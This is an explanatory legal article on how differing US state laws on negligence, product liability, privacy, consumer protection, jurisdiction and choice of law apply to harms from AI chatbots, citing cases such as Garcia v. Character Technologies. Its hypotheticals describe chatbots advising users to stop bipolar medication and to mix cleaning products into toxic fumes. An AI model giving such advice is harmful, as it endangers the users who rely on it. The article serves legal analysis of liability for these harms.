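# How differences between US state laws shape AI deployment, lawsuits and remedies for AI harms

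## How American law divides responsibility for harms caused by AI

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system hurts someone in the United States, state law mostly decides who pays. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. States have passed their own laws, based on sharply different philosophies, according to *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026), a review of the year by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Lawyers and lobbyists call the result a patchwork because differing state laws govern a single product sold nationwide. Much of the patchwork is far older than AI. Every state has its own rules on negligence, defective products, invasion of privacy and false advertising, and these apply to AI products as they do to others.

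A company with users in a dozen states may owe a dozen different sets of duties. This is a central complaint of *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that speaks for startups. Such a company can build to the strictest state's rules everywhere, switch off a product or feature for users in a particular place (geoblocking), or try to come under a more lenient law by choosing where it operates, contracts or litigates (regulatory arbitrage).

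Federal law could reduce the differences between state AI laws. Congress can preempt state laws, meaning override them with federal law, but it has not done so for AI in general. A company can also challenge a particular state's AI law in court under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from discriminating against or unduly burdening trade between states.

### Tort, privacy and consumer protection

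A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or selling a defective product, for which the injured person can sue for money. Judges built most of tort law one case at a time, and each state's highest court has final authority over that state's version. Legislatures can add to it or cut it back, and some cap what a jury may award. Under a California law included in MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), a survey by a firm that tracks bills for clients, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend itself in a suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

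Tort law can apply to AI products without mentioning AI. If a chatbot's advice puts someone in hospital, that person can argue that the maker was careless or that the chatbot was defective. The court then has to work out how rules made for cars and medicines apply to chatbots.

Privacy law protects people's control over information about themselves, such as their faces, voices, messages and medical histories. Part of it is tort law, since courts in most states let people sue over certain invasions, such as when someone publishes private facts about them. The rest is made up of statutes, some of which cover only specific kinds of information, such as fingerprints or recorded calls. Others give residents general rights over the data that any sizeable business holds on them, but many states have no general statute. Congress has legislated for particular sectors. The federal medical privacy law,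 for example, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not a chatbot company to which a user confides a diagnosis.

Consumer protection law governs how businesses deal with their customers. Every state has a statute against unfair or deceptive trade practices, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces a similar federal one. A business can violate these laws without physically injuring anyone, for example by falsely claiming that a product is safe. Existing consumer law covers new tools with little change, and Utah's legislature has stated explicitly that fraud committed with AI is still fraud. Legislatures have also used consumer protection law to create new duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Some of the most contested duties concern automated decision-making technology (ADMT), software that makes or materially influences decisions about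 people in areas such as hiring, lending or housing.

Any of these laws may bind both the developer, the company that builds an AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it on people. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a deployer, and so is an employer that screens applicants with someone else's software. Epstein Becker Green's lawyers warn clients that most state AI laws put duties on deployers too, so an organisation that buys a tool from a vendor still has legal responsibilities of its own.

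### Rules in advance, liability afterwards

California requires operators of companion chatbots, programs that converse with users much as a friend would, to tell children that they are talking to a machine and to suggest a break every three hours. An operator that skips the reminder breaks the law even if no child is harmed. Negligence law does not prescribe reminders or a particular design in advance. It applies only after someone is hurt, when a jury decides whether the company took reasonable care.

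Rules set in advance specify what a company must do and can prevent injuries, but only from dangers that legislators anticipated. Liability after an injury covers dangers nobody foresaw in detail, and the threat of it should make companies careful. But it works only if the injured person realises what caused the injury, finds a lawyer and can prove the link. Some injured people can do none of these things. For example, a job applicant rejected by a screening program may never learn that a program was involved.

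The two kinds of law affect each other. Utah gives suppliers of mental health chatbots a legal defence if they have adopted certain policies, so following a rule beforehand reduces liability later. Breaking a rule can also count against a company, since in many states a plaintiff can present a violation of a safety statute to the jury as evidence of carelessness.

### Who can enforce a law

An injured person can always try to sue in tort, but whether they can sue under a statute depends on what the legislature wrote. Some statutes contain a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a violation themselves instead of relying on a public official. Others leave enforcement to the attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, who is the only person allowed to enforce many AI laws. Legislatures also assign enforcement to agencies, such as a privacy regulator or the board that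 licenses doctors.

A private right of action does little on its own when each person's loss is small. If an app wrongly charges 100,000 people $20 each, hardly anyone will pay a lawyer to get $20 back. A class action, in which one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, combines those losses into a $2 million case. Statutory damages, which are a fixed sum per violation and require no proof of the amount of loss, would raise the claim to $100 million at $1,000 per person. However, a judge may refuse to let a nationwide class action proceed if its members' claims fall under many different state laws.

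A legal right may do little for people who cannot sue to enforce it, either individually or in a class action. They can complain to the attorney general but cannot make the office act, and if it does sue, the penalties may go to the state. Businesses defend this arrangement by arguing that private suits over technical violations enrich lawyers more than victims. Consumer advocates respond that a public office has few lawyers and many laws to enforce. Attorneys general can, however, demand information before filing suit, which ordinary plaintiffs cannot do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) describes several bills, including one that became law in Texas, that extend this power. The power helps when a company holds the evidence, but only if the office takes up the complaint.

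### How many state AI laws there are

States introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145, up from 635 and 99 the year before, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). For the first time, every state introduced at least one. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* lists the same number of bills but 144 enacted.

The best figures for 2026 come from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an association that serves the legislatures. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) reported on 25 November that NCSL had counted 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted. The 280 can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 145, because the two counts come from different sources. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026), from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, applied one method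 to both years and found a slight fall, from 121 AI laws by 1 July 2025 to 109 by the same date in 2026. More bills were introduced than the year before, a policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026), but it is less clear whether more of them became law.

The counts differ mostly because they cover different things. MultiState counts anything that touches AI, including committees that study it and permits for testing driverless cars. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, counts only bills likely to create direct duties for private developers and deployers, and leaves out criminal statutes and subjects such as elections and housing. The NCSL also publishes a narrower count for the private sector, which appears in *Five trends in the new state AI legislative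 session* (2026) from IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists.

| Period | Source of the count | What it takes in | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | MultiState | Anything AI-related | 1,208 | 144 |
| 2025 | NCSL, in IAPP | Private-sector AI bills | 589 | – |
| 2025 | Future of Privacy Forum | Bills likely to bind private developers or deployers | 210 | 20 (some then unsigned) |
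| 2025 | Babwah Brennen | AI laws, with 37 data-centre laws counted apart | – | 159 |
| 2026, to 1 July | Babwah Brennen | AI laws, with 28 data-centre laws counted apart | – | 109 |
| 2026, as of 25 November | NCSL, in Niparko | AI-related legislation | 1,539 | 280 |

Sources disagree even on how many states are active. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, credited 38 states with roughly 100 new laws in 2025, while Babwah Brennen found AI laws in 46. Counts also differ for laws on a single topic. Babwah Brennen counted 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, listed twelve states in September, but two of those, California and New York, had acted in 2025, which leaves ten. Babwah Brennen's count is probably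 higher because it covers "companion-chatbot or similar laws".

Timing and counting methods explain some of the remaining differences between counts of state AI laws. A count made in July misses any California bills signed later in the year. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that the governor was still deciding on a batch of AI bills in mid-September. New York often introduces two matching bills to make one law, and MultiState counts the pair as two introductions and one enactment. Of the 44 states that entered the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills carry over from 2025, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, so anyone counting must decide whether a carried-over bill is new. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold sessions only in odd-numbered years. Some law firms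 publish a running total instead of a yearly one, which is why Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) listed more than 200 state AI laws by the spring of 2026.

For someone harmed by an AI product, the number of useful laws is much smaller than any of these totals. Of the 144 laws that MultiState counted for 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people), 22 bound only public bodies and 27 required nothing of anyone. Only 28 put specific duties on private developers or deployers, and a duty does not always come with a right to sue. However, none of the counts include the judge-made law of negligence and defective products, which an injured person in any state can try to rely on.

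### Four people and one chatbot

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences between states. A company based in California sells a companion chatbot for $20 a month, using an AI model licensed from a larger developer. Four of its customers take medicine for bipolar disorder. They live in California, Illinois, Texas and a fourth state that has neither an AI statute nor a general privacy statute. Each tells the chatbot, speaking aloud, that the medicine makes them sluggish. The chatbot tells each of them to stop taking it that day, and they do. Within a month all four relapse, and each receives a $30,000 hospital bill. The company has kept recordings of their voices, and its advertisements described the app as safe for people under stress. All four customers had tapped "I agree" on the same terms of service without reading them.

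Courts use choice-of-law rules to decide which state's or country's law governs a dispute. The Texan received the advice in Texas, but the company wrote its safety rules in California, and the terms of service may specify which state's law applies. The choice matters because state laws differ. California has a companion chatbot law in force, while Illinois and Texas are not among the twelve states that Tobey and colleagues list as having one. But Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals, and Texas forbids the use of AI to encourage self-harm.

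The customers also need a court with personal jurisdiction, which is power over a particular defendant and depends on the defendant's ties to the state. The company's home state is the safe choice, but it may be far from the hospital and the witnesses. It is debatable whether a Texas court has power over a company whose only link to Texas is an app on people's phones. The company may try to settle the question in its terms of service with a forum selection clause, which specifies the court where the parties must bring disputes. Where a customer sues also affects which state's law applies, because each state's courts use their own choice-of-law rules.

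The claims also require different proof. In tort, each customer must prove that the chatbot's reply caused the relapse, and the company will point out that people with bipolar disorder stop their medicine for many reasons. A privacy claim over the voice recordings doesn't need that medical evidence, because it depends on what the company collected and whether the customer agreed. A consumer claim depends on whether the advertisements misled anyone.

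Finally, what a customer can recover depends on the claim and the state. Tort damages can cover the hospital bill, lost wages and suffering, subject to any state cap. The privacy claim may allow statutory damages in one state and nothing in another. A customer might recover only the $20 subscription fee through a consumer claim. The customer in the fourth state has no AI or general privacy statute to cite, and starts with the state's tort law, its general consumer statute and the same terms of service as the other three customers.

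## Which state's law applies, and which court can hear the case

Any of the four chatbot customers could win or lose before a judge considers the advice they received. The court must first settle whether a state's statute can apply to the company, whether the court has power over the company, and which state's law to use. The court and the law can come from different states. For example, a California court can hear a claim under an Illinois statute, and a Georgia court can have full power over a company but decide the case under another state's law.

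### How far a state's statute can reach

A legislature can base a statute's reach on the people it protects, conduct inside the state or sales there. The Texas AI statute that took effect in January 2026 uses all three. It covers anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. California's general privacy statute protects California residents but excludes commercial conduct that happens wholly outside the state. When a statute doesn't specify where it applies, judges decide. Illinois courts assume that such a statute covers only events that happened mainly in Illinois, so a company accused of misusing an Illinois resident's voice recording has reason to argue that it processed the recording on servers in another state.

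The Constitution limits how far a state's law can reach beyond its borders, mainly through the dormant Commerce Clause. The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept so tightly that they can't lie down or turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in other states bear most of the cost. Two farming groups asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere, but the Court refused. The older decisions the groups relied on had struck down price laws that shielded local dairies, distillers and beer sellers from competition, whereas California's law treated in-state and out-of-state farmers alike. *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality* points out that no justice accepted the broad rule.

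A company can still argue that a law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, a test that dates from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The pork producers lost on this too, but the justices disagreed about why. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought no court could weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Sotomayor and Kagan thought courts could weigh these, but that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden. Roberts and three others would have let the case go on, and Barrett agreed with them that the alleged burden was substantial, making five justices who held that view. An AI company might therefore do better against a law whose benefits are economic, because a court could weigh them against the law's costs.

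The Court also distinguished, without overruling, a 1982 case in which four justices had objected to an Illinois takeover law because it directly regulated transactions wholly outside Illinois. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, even Gorsuch's opinion retained the idea that something in the Constitution limits states to their own territory. Lower courts now disagree about what counts as wholly outside a state.

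Drug pricing has produced the clearest disagreement. Minnesota banned steep price rises on generic drugs sold to Minnesotans. Most manufacturers are elsewhere and sell to national wholesalers, which supply Minnesota's pharmacies. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, ruled in June 2025 that the law in effect controlled the earlier sale from manufacturer to wholesaler. The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* gives the court's example of a Colorado manufacturer that Minnesota could penalise for its price to a New Jersey distributor if the pills ended up in Minnesota. The trial judge had thought it critical that a manufacturer would be liable even after doing everything it could to keep its drugs out of the state.

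The Fourth Circuit struck down a similar Maryland law in 2018, before the pork case. But in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul* (2025), a federal judge in the Northern District of Illinois refused to block Illinois's version. The drug makers appealed, and in July 2026 they were still asking for more time to file a brief, according to a Seventh Circuit order in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul* (2026). If the appeal fails, the federal appeals courts will be openly split.

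AI often reaches people by a similar route. Suppose a developer in California licenses a model to a company in Ohio, which builds a chatbot that a Minnesotan uses. A Minnesota statute that fined the developer over the Ohio licence would look much like the drug law. A statute that required anyone offering the chatbot to Minnesotans to disclose that it is a machine would look more like the pork law, because it sets a condition for doing business in Minnesota. State laws aimed at developers far up the supply chain are therefore easier to challenge than laws aimed at deployers.

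Companies also used to argue that they could not tell where their users were. In 1997 a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material online for roughly that reason. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on state AI laws, argues that this argument no longer holds because platforms can now locate users and turn features on or off by state. It relies on a 2025 Supreme Court decision upholding a Texas age-verification law, although that was a free speech case. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* likewise argues that a state internet law's validity depends partly on whether a service can reliably tell which state a user is in.

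Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) disagree in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They say Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. Their objection is strongest against laws on how a developer trains a model, because a company can turn off a voice feature in one state fairly cheaply but can hardly train a separate model for each state. xAI included a dormant Commerce Clause claim in its April 2026 suit against Colorado's AI law, according to the National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

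### Which courts have power over an online company

A plaintiff can always sue a company where it is "at home", which normally means the states where it is incorporated and has its main office. For many AI companies, those are Delaware and California. A state may also treat registering to do business there as consent to be sued there over any claim. The Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law of that kind in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), and Georgia's highest court had interpreted Georgia law the same way in 2021.

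Everywhere else, the lawsuit has to be connected to the company's dealings with the state. In *Ford v. Montana* (2021), a woman had died in Montana when a tyre on her Ford Explorer failed, and a man had been seriously injured in Minnesota when the airbag in a Ford sedan did not open. Ford had built and first sold both cars elsewhere, and argued that only a state where it had designed, made or sold the particular car could hear the case. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. Ford had advertised, sold and serviced those same models in both states for years, and the victims lived and were hurt there. A claim must "arise out of or relate to" the company's dealings with the state, and the Court held that "relate to" doesn't require proof that those dealings caused the injury.

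By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that sells subscriptions across Georgia could not avoid a Georgia court just because an injured user signed up while living in Ohio. But the Court said in a footnote that it was not considering internet transactions, which left lower courts to decide whether an online company has targeted a state or has merely been available there.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, took a broad view of jurisdiction in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025). Brandon Briskin, a Californian, used his phone to buy athletic clothing from a shop whose website ran Shopify's payment software. He claimed that Shopify had secretly put tracking software on his phone, then collected and sold his personal data. The judges asked whether Shopify had expressly aimed its conduct at California, whether the claims arose out of that conduct, and whether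 it was fair to make Shopify defend itself there. Bloomberg Law's *Shopify En Banc Loss Opens Courthouse Doors for E-Commerce Cases* reports that they clearly answered yes to all three questions.

Shopify had replied that it operates the same way nationwide and so had not aimed at California in particular. The court overruled earlier Ninth Circuit decisions that supported this defence, reasoning that a company should not be able to direct its activities at every state yet be answerable in none. Public Citizen's *En Banc Ninth Circuit Rejects Differential Targeting Requirement for E-Commerce Personal Jurisdiction* quotes the court's requirement that the contacts be the company's "own choice" and not "random, isolated, or fortuitous". Critics objected to the ruling, including in *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog. Read broadly,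 the decision could expose a small website to suits in every western state where someone loads its pages.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, has been stricter. In *Johnson v. TheHuffingtonPost.com* (2021), it held that a Texan could not sue the news site in Texas over an article about him, even though Texans read the site and saw advertisements on it. The Texan in the chatbot example has a stronger argument for jurisdiction than Johnson did, having paid the company $20 a month, but could still expect more difficulty establishing it than the Californian.

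Jurisdiction rulings on AI companies have mostly involved defendants whose ties to the state went beyond having users there. Failla (2025), in *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, let two newspaper publishers sue the maker of an AI search engine in New York. Perplexity is a Delaware company with its head office in San Francisco, but the publishers alleged that it had also registered in New York, rented an office and employed a co-founder there, and advertised in Times Square. Failla found that it did business in New York much as a traditional company would. The judge then weighed Perplexity's inconvenience against factors such as New York's interest in the case and the publishers' interest in convenient relief. The balance favoured the publishers, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc* (2025). The decision is less helpful to someone suing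 a company that has no office or staff in the state.

It is harder to establish a court's jurisdiction over the people who run an AI company than over the company itself. Megan Garcia sued in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to characters on the Character.AI chatbot app. The company did not dispute the Florida court's jurisdiction, but its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, did. Garcia conceded in the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) that the founders' own ties to Florida weren't enough, and relied on a doctrine that treats a company and its owners as one. It requires proof that the owners controlled the company so completely that it had no real separate existence, that they used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that this caused the harm. The judge did not dismiss the founders, which Garcia's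 lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project considered a notable win. By August the founders were again arguing that they had no connection to Florida, according to Mealey's *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025).

### How a court chooses between states' laws

A court with jurisdiction over the company must still decide which law to apply. Unlike European Union countries, American states don't share a common set of rules for this, but most use some version of three methods in injury cases.

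About ten states, including Georgia and Virginia, apply the law of the place of injury. In the usual illustration, an 1892 Alabama case, railway workers in Alabama failed to notice a defective link between two freight cars. The link broke in Mississippi and injured a brakeman from Alabama who worked for an Alabama railway. Alabama law would have let him recover and Mississippi law would not, but the Alabama court applied Mississippi law because the injury happened there. Under this method, it doesn't matter where a company trained a model or wrote its safety rules. The method is quick to apply to a physical injury but works poorly when a chatbot spreads a false accusation to readers in forty states at once.

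Even this rule has exceptions. Georgia's highest court refused in 1996 to apply Virginia law to a crash in Virginia, because Virginia did not hold carmakers strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness). Georgia courts also apply other states' statutes but replace their judge-made rules with Georgia's own.

Roughly half the states, including Delaware, Illinois and Texas, apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The judge considers where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties live or do business, and where their relationship was centred. The judge weighs each connection by how much it matters to the issue at hand, so the law of the state with the most connections does not automatically apply. For personal injuries, the law of the state where the injury happened applies unless another state has a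 stronger connection. A judge may apply different states' laws to different issues in one case, for example using the law of the state where the conduct happened for punitive damages, since those exist to punish the conduct.

California's courts ask whether the states' laws really differ, then whether each law's purpose gives its state an interest in having it applied. If both states do have an interest, the courts apply the law of the state whose interest would suffer more if its law were ignored. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), brokers in Atlanta recorded calls with clients in California. Georgia allows recording with one person's consent, while California requires everyone's. California's Supreme Court held that California's rule governed future calls, because otherwise companies could avoid it by calling from another state. But it refused to award money for past recordings,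 because the brokers might reasonably have relied on Georgia law.

The Constitution bars a state's courts from applying their own state's law without good reason. Kansas courts applied Kansas law to a nationwide class of about 28,000 people who were owed interest on gas royalties, though almost all the leases were in other states. The Supreme Court rejected this in *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985). A judge hearing a class action by chatbot users from all fifty states therefore can't apply one state's law to everyone just to simplify the case.

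### When the case moves to another court

Disputes between citizens of different states often end up in federal court, because a defendant sued away from home can usually move the case there if more than $75,000 is at stake. Moving the case does not change which state's law applies, because the Supreme Court held in *Klaxon v. Stentor* (1941) that a federal court must use the choice-of-law rules of the state it sits in. Otherwise, state and federal courts in the same state could apply different laws to the same case.

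A federal judge can also transfer a case to a federal court in another state for the convenience of the parties and witnesses. After a plane crashed into Boston Harbor in 1960, families of some of the dead sued in Pennsylvania. The defendants wanted to move the cases to Massachusetts, which capped damages for a death at $20,000. In *Van Dusen v. Barrack* (1964), the Supreme Court held that after a transfer at the defendants' request, the new court must choose the law as a court in the original state, here Pennsylvania, would have.

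The first court's rules still apply after a transfer, even when the plaintiff requested it. Albert Ferens lost a hand to a harvester in Pennsylvania and waited too long to bring an injury claim there. He sued the manufacturer, Deere, in Mississippi, which allowed six years, and then had the case transferred to Pennsylvania. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the Mississippi deadline still applied. But if the first court transfers a case because it lacks personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant, the receiving court generally uses its own state's rules.

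Forum selection clauses are the main exception. In *Atlantic Marine v. U.S. District Court* (2013), a Texas subcontractor sued in Texas despite a contract that required disputes to go to Virginia. The Supreme Court held that judges should enforce a valid clause in all but exceptional cases. After a transfer under such a clause, the new court does not apply the first court's choice-of-law rules, because a plaintiff who files in the wrong place should not gain more favorable law. For an app's users, whether the clause is valid depends on how they agreed to it.

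### A Georgian, a Californian model and a Virginian server

Suppose a woman in Georgia asks an AI assistant how to clean a drain. It tells her to mix two products, and the fumes damage her lungs. The company is incorporated in Delaware and has its head office in California, where it trained the model. The reply came from a server in Virginia. She sues for negligence. A jury values the injury at $1 million and finds her 50 percent to blame, because both bottles carried a warning.

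States treat shared blame differently. California reduces her award by her share of the blame, so she gets $500,000. Delaware does the same if her share is no greater than the company's, so she gets $500,000 there too. In Georgia, a plaintiff who is 50 percent or more responsible recovers nothing. In Virginia, a plaintiff who is even slightly at fault normally recovers nothing.

Georgia almost certainly has the power to legislate for this sale, since the company sold its product to a Georgian in Georgia. A Georgia court probably has power over the company too, either because the company is registered there or, under *Ford*, because it sells the same assistant throughout the state. But the court would apply Georgia law because the injury happened there, and she would lose. If the company moved the case to federal court and then had it transferred to California for convenience, the California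 judge would have to apply Georgia's rules, and she would still lose.

She could sue from the start in California, where the company is at home. Her lawyer would argue that Georgia's bar exists to protect defendants, and that Georgia has little reason to protect a California company from a Georgian. California's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), when it refused to let California drivers benefit from a Mexican limit on damages, although that crash happened in California. The company would cite *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). There the same court applied an Oklahoma time limit to block a Californian's asbestos claim, because the exposure happened in Oklahoma and a state has a strong interest in deciding liability for business done within it. She could lose that argument, but California gives her the best chance of recovering anything.

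Delaware also has jurisdiction. Its court would start from the place of injury, Georgia, where she lives and used the assistant. The company's head office is in California, where the training also took place, and its only connection to Delaware is its incorporation there. The court would most likely apply Georgia law, so Delaware's more generous rule would not help her. A Virginia court may not have jurisdiction over the company unless the server there counts as a strong enough connection to her claim. If the court does have jurisdiction, it would also apply Georgia law, as the law of the place of injury.

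| Where she files | Whose choice-of-law rules | Law that probably governs | Her award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Georgia: place of injury | Georgia | $0 |
| Georgia, then transfer to California for convenience | Georgia | Georgia | $0 |
| Georgia, then transfer to California under a valid forum clause | California: compares states' interests | California or Georgia | $500,000 or $0 |
| California | California | California or Georgia | $500,000 or $0 |
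| California, then transfer to Georgia for convenience | California | California or Georgia | $500,000 or $0 |
| Delaware | Delaware: most significant relationship | Georgia | $0 |
| Virginia, if the court has jurisdiction | Virginia: place of injury | Georgia | $0 |

A clause that sends her to California, which the company presumably wrote for its own convenience, could therefore improve her case. But terms of service usually name a governing law as well, and if that choice covers injury claims, the judge may never compare the states' interests. The choice of law would not have mattered if the jury had put her share of the blame one percentage point lower, at 49 percent, because Georgia and California would then both have awarded her $510,000.

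## Injury claims: how tort law differs from state to state

The Georgian who breathed the fumes lost in her home state because the jury blamed her for half of the injury. A jury divides blame only after the plaintiff has proved the rest of the claim, and states also differ on many of those earlier steps. People who blame an AI product for an injury usually claim both negligence, meaning that the company was careless, and strict product liability, meaning that the product was defective, however careful the company was.

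### Negligence

A plaintiff must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the injury, and that they suffered a loss.

Judges decide whether a duty exists, so a company can win on this point without facing a jury. A company that sells an app normally owes its users reasonable care, but that duty is less clear when the user makes the final, harmful choice. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. California's Supreme Court held that counsellors who aren't therapists have no duty to prevent a suicide. A chatbot company could cite that decision, and a family would answer that the pastors had not designed and sold a product.

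States also disagree about duties to strangers. Since *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), a California therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The Texas Supreme Court refused to create such a duty in 1999. The disagreement matters for claims that a chatbot company should have reported a violent user, although even in California the company would argue that the duty doesn't apply because it is not a therapist.

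If the company had a duty, the jury decides whether the company met it. The evidence is much the same in every state, mainly what the company tested before release and what its staff already knew about the danger.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Delaware, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia don't recognise strict liability in tort for defective products, so an injured person there must prove negligence or rely on the warranties that the law adds to a sale. In the other states, a plaintiff claiming strict liability must first show that what injured them was a product.

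Courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. They also generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, so a reader who follows bad advice in a book usually can't sue the publisher for a defective product. Ohio's product liability statute defines a product as tangible property, which makes it harder to bring such claims over software. The European Union has settled the question with a directive that counts software as a product.

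Social media cases show that US courts have not settled whether online platforms are products or services. In 2023, a California state judge dismissed a design claim against Meta because Facebook, which connects users, was more like a service. Later that year, a federal judge in California assessed platforms feature by feature instead of classifying them as a whole, and allowed some claims to proceed. OpenAI seems to see an advantage in being classified as a service. In its filings in the California cases over ChatGPT, the company calls the chatbot a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

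### Defective design and missing warnings

States use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits and the cost of making it safer.

A California plaintiff can challenge a product's design under either the consumer-expectation test or the risk-utility test. Under the risk-utility test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers. Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectation test in 2015 and declined to make plaintiffs prove that a better design existed. Texas requires plaintiffs to show a safer alternative design that was technically and economically feasible when the product left the company's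 control and would not have substantially impaired the product's usefulness.

The Texas rule could be especially hard to apply to AI. Nobody wrote the line of code that produced a given reply, so a plaintiff can't just point to the faulty part and propose a replacement. National Law Review makes this point by quoting Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses the words it does. But a plaintiff could propose an alternative design that doesn't involve rebuilding the model, such as an age check or a filter on the replies, and show that a competitor already uses one.

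A company can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger. The plaintiff must show that a warning would have made a difference, but Texas courts generally presume that a user would have read and followed an adequate warning. California courts require the plaintiff to prove it.

### Causation when someone dies by suicide

Judges long treated suicide as an independent act that broke the causal link between the defendant's wrong and the death. Most states now have exceptions, but their scope varies.

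Georgia allows claims over a suicide only in narrow circumstances. The plaintiff must show either that the defendant had a special relationship with the person who died or that the defendant's wrong drove that person into a state of rage or frenzy. In *City of Richmond Hill v. Maia* (2017), a police officer had shown one of a girl's classmates photographs of her injuries from an earlier suicide attempt, and the girl later killed herself. Georgia's Supreme Court held that the city was not liable. The Illinois Supreme Court was nearly as strict in 2015, when it rejected a suicide claim against a landlord who had begun demolishing a building while a family still lived in it.

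Missouri's Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in 2011, in a case about a man who killed himself after an operation left him in severe pain. It let a jury decide, with help from experts, whether the death was a natural result of the injury. A Texas statute lets a defendant raise suicide as a defence only if it was the sole cause of the harm, and the defence fails if the defendant's breach of a legal standard contributed.

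These rules could decide a chatbot case without any dispute about AI. If two families in different states sued with nearly identical transcripts, one case could go to a jury while a judge ended the other.

### What can shrink or end a proven claim

Beyond liability, the differences between states are easier to show in a table. The table includes Florida because of its chatbot cases. Florida handled shared blame the way California does until 2023, when it adopted a stricter rule.

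| | California | Florida | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design test | Either test | Consumer expectation | Either, but risk-utility governs if a party raises it | Safer alternative design required |
| Plaintiff partly to blame | Award shrinks by their share | Nothing if over 50% to blame | Nothing if over 50% to blame | Nothing if over 50% to blame |
| Time to sue for an injury | 2 years | 2 years in negligence, 4 for a defective product | 2 years | 2 years |
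| Parents of a dead adult who left children | Usually can't sue | Can't recover for grief | Can't recover | Can sue |

Other states set shorter or longer deadlines. Tennessee normally gives an injured person one year to sue, and Maine gives six. Many states start counting the time only when the person discovers the injury or should have discovered it, and pause the count for children.

None of the four states in the table caps pain and suffering damages in an ordinary injury case, but some other states do. Tennessee's usual limit is $750,000, rising to $1 million for catastrophic injuries, and Colorado raised its general limit to $1.5 million for suits filed from 2025. New York has long confined wrongful-death awards mostly to financial losses, which are small when a child dies. Its governor vetoed bills passed in 2022, 2023 and 2024 that would have allowed damages for grief.

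### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, tested several of these rules. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. On such a motion, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. Denying the motion lets the case continue without deciding whether the allegations are true or anyone is liable.

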